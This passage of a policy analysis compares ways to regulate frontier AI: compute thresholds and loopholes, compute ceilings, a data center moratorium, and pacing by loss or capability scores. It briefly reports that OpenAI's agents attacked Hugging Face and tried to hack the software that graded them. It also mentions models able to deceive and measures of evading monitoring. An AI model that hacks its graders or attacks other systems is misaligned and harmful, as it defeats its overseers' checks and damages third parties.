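Other estimates are much lower. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year, which matches what OpenAI found for image classifiers in 2020. The last row of the table is hypothetical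 and shows what would happen if AI-assisted research sped up the gains.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |

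Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check, though a single pair of models is weak evidence. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months later and scored about the same on MMLU with less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. This implies that training became about 2.9 times as compute-efficient each year, which is probably an underestimate because DeepSeek-V3 was much better on harder questions.

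Any rate based on benchmarks also mixes several causes. A later model may need less compute to reach the same score because its developer found a better training method, trained it on a stronger model's outputs, or trained it on material that resembles the tests. A sixfold gain on common benchmarks also needn't mean a sixfold gain in other abilities, such as guiding laboratory work with viruses.

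How often a legislature needs to update the threshold depends on which rate of progress is right. If 10^26 marked the right level of ability when Newsom signed SB 53 about 14 months ago, the equivalent figure now is about 5.5 × 10^25 at the slowest rate in the table and 1.2 × 10^25 at the sixfold annual rate. An update every few years might be enough if progress is slow, but at the sixfold rate even a perfect annual update would leave the threshold up to six times too high just before each revision.

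### Distillation, reuse, post-training and inference

A developer can also stay below a threshold on purpose. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examine four techniques that reduce training compute while preserving or increasing a model's capabilities: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing existing models to train a new one, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute at inference. They want to fix the thresholds rather than abolish them. How much each threshold needs fixing depends on what the law counts toward it.

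**Distillation** is probably the largest gap on the training side. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion active parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Using it to generate one trillion tokens of training text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on that text and nine trillion other tokens takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU counts both, for a total of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but it doesn't count the parent's training, so the student stays well below the threshold.

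California's definition doesn't mention distillation. New York's original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, but the state seems to have dropped that clause when it adopted California's approach. A distillation rule would need some such minimum, because chatbots have written a great deal of the text on the internet, and a rule that added the parent model's compute to that of every model trained on such text could cover student projects.

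Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and company B trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic-risk duties, but B used only 22% as much compute as A. Applied alone, the one-third test would leave neither company with those duties. The test is only indicative, though, so the Commission could decide otherwise.

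California's compute count includes both the original training run and any later changes that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, so a company that extends or expands its own models can't restart the count from zero. The wording is less clear when the earlier model belongs to someone else. On one reading, a start-up that slightly adjusts a downloaded model trained with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer.

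**Post-training** is the best covered. The EU counts fine-tuning and other steps that improve a model before release, and California's law names both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The revoked US order used only the phrase "trained using", which left unclear whether post-training counted. The question matters more now than when Heim and Koessler estimated post-training at around 1% of pretraining compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining. A model that used 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and the same number for reinforcement learning would cross California's threshold only because the law counts both.

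No rule in the table counts the compute used to run a finished model (inference). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model answering in one pass needs only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The second model's training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

Users can often run the extra computation at little cost. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so 100 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, take about 2 × 10^17 operations. One H100 at 40% of peak speed could perform them in under nine minutes, although real systems often run less efficiently when generating text.

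Inference compute would be hard to add to a training threshold. The developer doesn't know in advance how much computation users will devote to a problem, and a total for all users would mostly measure popularity. A better remedy is to evaluate models with ample inference compute and the software tools a determined user would have. The EU's capability test allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model on evidence other than compute. Ansari also considers ways to monitor and control inference directly, but finds none adequate against a state determined to evade them.

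### Claude models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan wrote that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent gains in ability, though compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

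The low figure seems to include post-training, since *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said it did. But "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations and that some smaller ones may have learned partly from a larger one. If so, a count that leaves out the larger model understates the compute behind the smaller ones.

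The disclosure means that a model can advance the frontier without legally being a "frontier model" under a rule set at 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for such a model, although it could choose to. The company itself is covered if it has trained, or started training, even one model above the threshold. A rival that had never done so would have no duties under the law, however capable its systems were.

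The EU's threshold probably still covers many of these models, but Kaplan's statement doesn't establish that, since "under 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24. Anthropic had given a hint in early 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). At the rental price used above, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold.

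If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP using less than 10^25 after about 11 months. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25, it would take less than five months. The leading companies will probably use most of the efficiency gains to train stronger models, and so remain above a fixed threshold of 10^25. Companies that only match last year's best models can fall below it, even though their models have the abilities that justified the duties a year earlier.

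The disclosure also weakens the case for raising the EU's threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Commission would have fewer models to supervise, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission would have to identify the capable ones by other means and designate them individually.

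California faces the opposite choice, whether to lower its threshold. Its Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many of the models Kaplan described, along with older and weaker models that used the same amount of compute less efficiently. SB 53's duties are light enough that covering those weaker models would burden their developers fairly little. The burden would be much greater if the state also adopted the mandatory testing and standards that its November report recommends.

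## Hard ceilings on compute and data centers

A compute ceiling would ban training runs above a set size, whereas the laws now in force only add duties above their thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects reporting thresholds to rise over time so that they continue to cover only a few of the largest systems. A ceiling would have to stay fixed or fall, because better methods let smaller runs produce the same ability. Belfield would let notification develop into an approval system, in which a regulator could refuse runs it considered too risky. Even under that system, a company with a good enough safety case could train a model of any size, which a ceiling would not allow.

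Ceilings appeal to supporters of a superintelligence ban because they apply before there is a model to test. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, rather than testing for that ability.

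Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also prefer compute as the trigger. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. *Taking control* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it estimated to be around the size of ChatGPT.

### Four draft ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four give numbers. Two are MIRI's draft and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The others are *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and several co-authors, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

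| Proposal | No training above | Other limits | Oversight starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

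The originals are less uniform than they appear in the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling and write that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny", which sounds more like a reporting threshold. But the rest of their paper describes a "pause button" that would stop larger runs, partly through chips that won't compute beyond a set amount. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table probably gives the intended reading.

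Aguirre's speed limit applies to finished models. It caps how fast a single AI system can run inference, counting all the networks and software that work together in it. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. The cap seems to let a company run many separate copies of a model, as long as no single system exceeds it. The existing laws have no such limit.

*Keep the Future Human* also counts training compute more broadly. It applies the usual figure to a network trained on human-created data, which implies that a developer who trains on another model's outputs must count more compute. That would narrow the distillation gap in the European rules, but someone would have to trace where the training text came from.

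A limit on computing speed can matter more than the ceiling on total operations. A training cluster that is held to the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and achieves 40% of that peak would need almost eight years to reach a ceiling of 10^27 operations. In one year it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26. If a company seized control of a lawful cluster and started an illegal run, other parties would have years to react.

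### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

MIRI puts its ceiling below the compute of models that already exist, because nobody knows how much a dangerous system would need. It compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff an unknown distance away, where the sensible response is to brake. MIRI doesn't think today's frontier models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thinks they may be close to some abilities it worries about, such as automating AI research. The ceiling also leaves a margin for methods to improve in the one or two years that MIRI imagines will pass between the draft and the agreement taking effect.

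Aguirre's ceiling has the narrower purpose of preventing a runaway process that ends in superintelligence. He accepts that a compute limit won't stop AGI from disrupting society unless the limit is quite low. For AGI, he relies on regulation and legal liability, with the strictest liability for systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality. *A Narrow Path* seeks a response to extinction risk that would hold for at least 20 years, which a fixed ceiling of 10^27 could hardly do by itself.

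The higher ceilings look generous next to the Claude models of 2026, most of which could use at least ten times more compute and still fit under 10^27. That may not trouble someone who considers the current frontier acceptable, but a ceiling meant to stop the next dangerous step has to be low enough to affect the companies taking it.

One reason to set a higher ceiling is that it would be easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centers down to about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. Running at 40% of peak speed, a facility of that size that inspectors overlooked could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in three days, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27.

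The lower ceiling also applies to many more people. At the $2 an hour used earlier for renting an H100, 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million, which many start-ups could afford, and 10^27 cost about $1.4 billion, which only very rich companies and governments could afford.

### The 16-chip line

MIRI's draft would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed that limit by accident. The idea is that a smaller cluster takes too long to do anything dangerous.

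Running at 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15. They would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where oversight of training begins, and about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24.

MIRI's own figures are 7.3 days and two years. MIRI assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed and use a less precise number format, in which an H100 is about twice as fast. The draft counts operations in the format used whenever that gives the higher total, so switching formats gives a developer more speed but doesn't lower the count.

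The limit on further training of older models is easier to break, since anyone can download many of them. MIRI accepts that governments can't stop people from using these models but thinks they can prevent large modifications. Yet 16 H100 chips would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions, so a small group could train a strong older model past the legal limit on unmonitored hardware. The draft suggests that the cluster threshold might have to fall to eight H100s, but that would only double the time needed to reach the limit.

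A larger cluster would still be illegal if it were split among several buildings, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a job. Splitting it would make it harder to find, though, and MIRI concedes that even a single site with 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

### Restricting research on algorithms

MIRI's draft assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips today would take about five after one year, two after two years and only one after three. Governments would then have to monitor individual computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest ceilings equals just over six years of such progress.

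Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is estimated to have cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than today's methods.

A ceiling alone would slow research somewhat, since researchers need computing power to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates what share of past innovations would have been possible under various caps. Even doubling a cap changes that share fairly little. If past trends continue, the median innovation in 2028, among those that need significant compute, will take 10^24 FLOP, so about half of them would fit under MIRI's ceiling.

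The *International Agreement* therefore also restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose training or reduce the compute it needs. It restricts work on distributed training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips, because a data center with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

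The most obvious objection is the harm to science. MIRI calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argues that a halt would fail without them. The draft exempts work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modeling and medical diagnosis, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. This protects a hospital that applies known methods to a new disease, but is less help to a researcher who invents a faster way to train models on medical scans, because the same method might also speed up chatbot training.

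That example also shows why the restriction is hard to define. The draft covers methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute, but does not quantify either term. MIRI proposes that the international body answer researchers' questions and revise what is restricted as the field changes, while national agencies provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Researchers would have somewhere to seek guidance, but a few officials would have a great deal of power over a whole science.

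Enforcement may be the hardest part, since a few people with ordinary computers can come up with a useful idea. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps hundreds of them critical to frontier work. It expects most researchers to obey the law, and others to be discouraged by losing funding and the chance to publish. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be limited to approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of illegal research. MIRI admits that a small group working on a different approach to AI might escape notice.

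These replies make it plausible that the restrictions would greatly slow progress, but not that they would stop it. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence. An H100 at full speed performs that many operations in a little over a day. If the reader is right, no ceiling would work for long once the method was known.

### The data center moratorium as a limit on buildings

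The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would limit data centers instead of training runs. It would stop new construction, upgrades and projects already under way. The U.S. Senate draft covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

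The power figure is easy to check but allows a lot of training. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a 20-megawatt site could hold about 20,000. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in a day and a half and 10^25 in about two weeks. A developer who wanted to build a site just under 20 megawatts would still have to argue that it wasn't for AI "at scale".

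The moratorium would end only when Congress expressly lifted it, after passing laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and affected communities could reject them. The bill therefore covers much more than dangerous models. By the time of the announcement, more than 100 communities had adopted their own moratoriums, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

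The bill has a large gap as a limit on AI development, because companies could keep using the chips they already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each performs like an H100, one percent of them could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in under five months. The ban on upgrades might stop companies from replacing old chips with faster ones, but the bill doesn't define upgrading.

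Even ControlAI opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States alone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour expect companies to put the money into better algorithms instead. They cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares the roughly $43,000 it may have cost to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about $73 for an equivalent model now. They also expect companies to build abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates, and call a ban in one country unilateral disarmament.

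The bill tries to prevent relocation by prohibiting exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Few other countries would be likely to qualify at first, since the United States doesn't have such laws itself. The export ban would make it hard to move American-controlled chips abroad. But it wouldn't cover data centers already in other countries, and it would give foreign governments a strong reason to make their own chips or buy them elsewhere.

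### The case against ceilings

A ceiling stops useful models along with dangerous ones. MIRI acknowledges that a limit set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". Under its draft, people could keep using existing models, and the international body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. But exemptions require the judgments that a simple number was supposed to avoid. A general model that reads medical scans could also write software, so officials would have to decide whether it counts as medical technology.

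Ceilings also protect whoever is ahead when they take effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to the *International Agreement*. The owners of those models could keep selling them, while a new company could not train a competitor with as much compute. Newcomers could still build on downloadable models, but the best private models might have no legal rival for decades.

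The draft would protect the leading countries too. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council, and each would have a veto. Their inspectors would have to approve every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, including those in other countries. MIRI argues that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers. That may be true, but other governments would have to let two foreign powers decide what their own researchers may train.

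Cheating also becomes more valuable when everyone else obeys. If all other developers stayed at 10^24 FLOP, one secret run of 10^26 would use 100 times as much compute as any lawful new model. MIRI replies that everyone loses in a race to superintelligence, including whoever gets there first. That argument would deter a government that shares MIRI's view of the danger, but not one that expects to control the resulting system.

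The draft provides for sanctions against governments that aren't persuaded and, as a last resort, "drastic actions" that could include pre-emptive ones in self-defense. Enforcing a ceiling this way could itself lead to war. A country could also openly leave the agreement and use the chips it already had. With 100,000 H100s, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Destroying existing chips and dismantling their supply chain might lengthen the delay to a decade or more. MIRI decided against this because it would sacrifice the benefits of running current AI systems.

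Developers can also move out of a country if it is the only one to set a ceiling, which is why *Keep the Future Human* treats prohibitions as an international matter. MIRI estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Leahy and Alfour propose agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined, so that none has to stop first. Companies could keep training larger models during the negotiations.

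## Limiting the pace of progress by loss, capability scores or research effort

Unlike a compute ceiling, which sets a level that developers may never pass, a limit on pace lets them reach any level eventually, as long as they don't get there too fast. The AI Futures Project defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a specified level of ability appears in a jurisdiction. The phrase comes from a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

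Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause, which halts progress and then resumes it, perhaps in a worse position. Pacing means going faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up. Leicht complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. Whoever controls the speed has to measure it first, and the proposals of November 2026 differ on whether to measure how well models predict text, how they score on tests, or how much compute companies use to improve them.

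### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that two developments persuaded him the industry should slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

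The September essay proposes slowing the growth of AI abilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models do show such behavior, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well. But some of that time would be wasted if the hardest control problems appear only in models stronger than today's.

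Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, limits agreed on by democratic governments and industry, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. None of them forbids a final result. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) again calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Supporters of a superintelligence ban will see the lack of a ban as the plan's main defect, because delaying a system by two years doesn't make it any safer if it is too dangerous to build at all.

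### A waiting period before AI improves AI

The second essay outlines five principles for legislation. The first three concern risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The fifth would block the training or deployment of models whose abilities had outgrown their safety and security.

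Anthropic has adopted a version of this rule. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but staff may use it for safety and security work. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest.

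A short wait does little by itself, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would let them work r times as fast, waiting W days sets them back by

W × (1 − 1/r) days

If a new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back about 3 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 18. If the model doubles the speed of research, the losses are 7 and 45 days. A 90-day wait would also keep a company's research one generation behind its best model if the company finished a new model every 90 days. Amodei makes a more modest argument for the 14-day wait, that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

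The rule also needs a definition of "significantly more capable", or a company could make a series of small upgrades and never wait. Developers often keep training a model for weeks after it becomes useful, so a partly trained version could do research before the 14-day wait begins. Companies could also label other research as safety work to qualify for the exemption, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

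### How to calculate pretraining loss

The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the beginning of the sentence, looks up the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next, and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all the words. In this example the probabilities are invented:

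| Actual next word | Probability from model A | Loss | Probability from model B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 8% | 2.53 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 5% | 3.00 |
| Average | | 2.61 | | 2.07 |

Model B predicts better, so its loss is lower. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same information on another scale, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Perplexity is about 13.6 for model A and 7.9 for model B. Model A's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among 14 equally likely words, and model B's is roughly that of a choice among eight.

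Developers can calculate a model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, before they have taught the model to answer questions or use tools. They can also forecast the loss from smaller runs before starting a large one, so a limit on loss would provide some of the early warning that makes compute limits attractive. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms, since a more efficient algorithm reaches the same loss with fewer operations.

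### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the industry to use loss as a shared measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. The post also published OpenAI's own loss measurements, although they help competitors judge the company's position.

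Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. Each limit would be a conditional pause. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of this approach.

The first problem is that companies' loss figures are hard to compare. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 100 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. Another company's software splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens, and its model predicts the passage equally well. Its total is also 90, but its average is 1.00. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Companies would also need to use the same test text,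 which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare fairly easily.

Regulators also have no table for converting a loss of 0.80 into a practical evaluation, such as whether a model can design a virus or break into a bank. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator would have to choose the limit largely by looking at existing models and deciding how much further to let companies go.

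The third weakness is that loss leaves out progress made after pretraining. The fourth is that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, which is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. Reducing loss on a test from 0.90 to 0.80 removes a quarter of the avoidable error if the lowest achievable loss is 0.50, but two thirds if it is 0.75. Equal reductions in loss may therefore correspond to very different gains in ability.

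### Seven times faster since February

OpenAI's data give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own codebase that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in about six months as it did in the whole earlier period.

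A limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate, but takes less than four months at the new one. Companies could therefore agree on a limit that seems distant and reach it before they have settled how to judge the monitoring milestone.

The exact ratio may be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. The figures also may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens would raise the newer models' loss and hide some of the progress made around 2024, so the early line may be too flat. But a change in 2024 can't explain a steep decline that began in 2026.

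### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded by publishing the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first two columns of figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. The losses are approximate. The last column gives public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

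| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A minimum loss set just below GPT-4o's would have allowed o1 and o3 but forbidden the weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's independent scores put the four OpenAI models in the same order, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

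All these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was improving slowly and most progress came from reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a limit on loss can miss a lot of progress, but it is weaker evidence about late 2026, when pretraining is improving quickly again. Further gains from later training may also require better pretraining, in which case a limit on loss would eventually hold those gains back too. Larsen and colleagues aren't sure that better pretraining is needed. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

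The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can shift the figure by choosing what to train on and how to format the test. In an extreme case described by Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once. A milder trick is to make the model scatter 5% of its probability over random tokens. Every correct token then gets 95% of the probability it would have had, which adds about 0.05 to the loss, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The developer could undo the change at any time.

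Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to reveal abilities the company has hidden. But a company may have an innocent reason to switch from predicting the next token to predicting several at once, or to train on material that worsens the model's loss, so the auditor has to decide whether such a change is research or evasion.

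The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results may learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended. For example, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the software that graded them. A company could comply with a perplexity limit and still end up with more systems of that kind.

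Kaplan proposes tracking general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, but each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels. The ability to evade monitoring and the speedup of AI research are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to define. oaoage reports that Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and says there is no solid science of alignment yet. This is also a problem for Pachocki's plan, because the milestone for lifting each limit has to measure progress in alignment science.

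### A cap on a combined score

A regulator could instead limit the Epoch Capabilities Index itself. Its central difficulty is that companies don't test every model on every benchmark. The index deals with this by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, according to a reference note titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In a simple form,

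expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability.

If a = 1 and Model A gets 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, its ability is 1.39 above the difficulty of the easy one and 1.39 below that of the hard one. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and got 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 1.39 ahead of A, and the formula predicts that it would get about 94% on the easy benchmark. Epoch AI does this for many models and benchmarks at once and converts the results to a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

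Capability scores include the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss curve didn't steepen until almost two years later, so anyone limiting the pace of AI progress by loss alone would have missed the first acceleration.

As with a capability red line, nobody could check compliance with a cap on the index until the model existed. Scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say with confidence whether it met a cap of 155. A company that wanted a low score could also submit its model with little time to reason or with poor tools.

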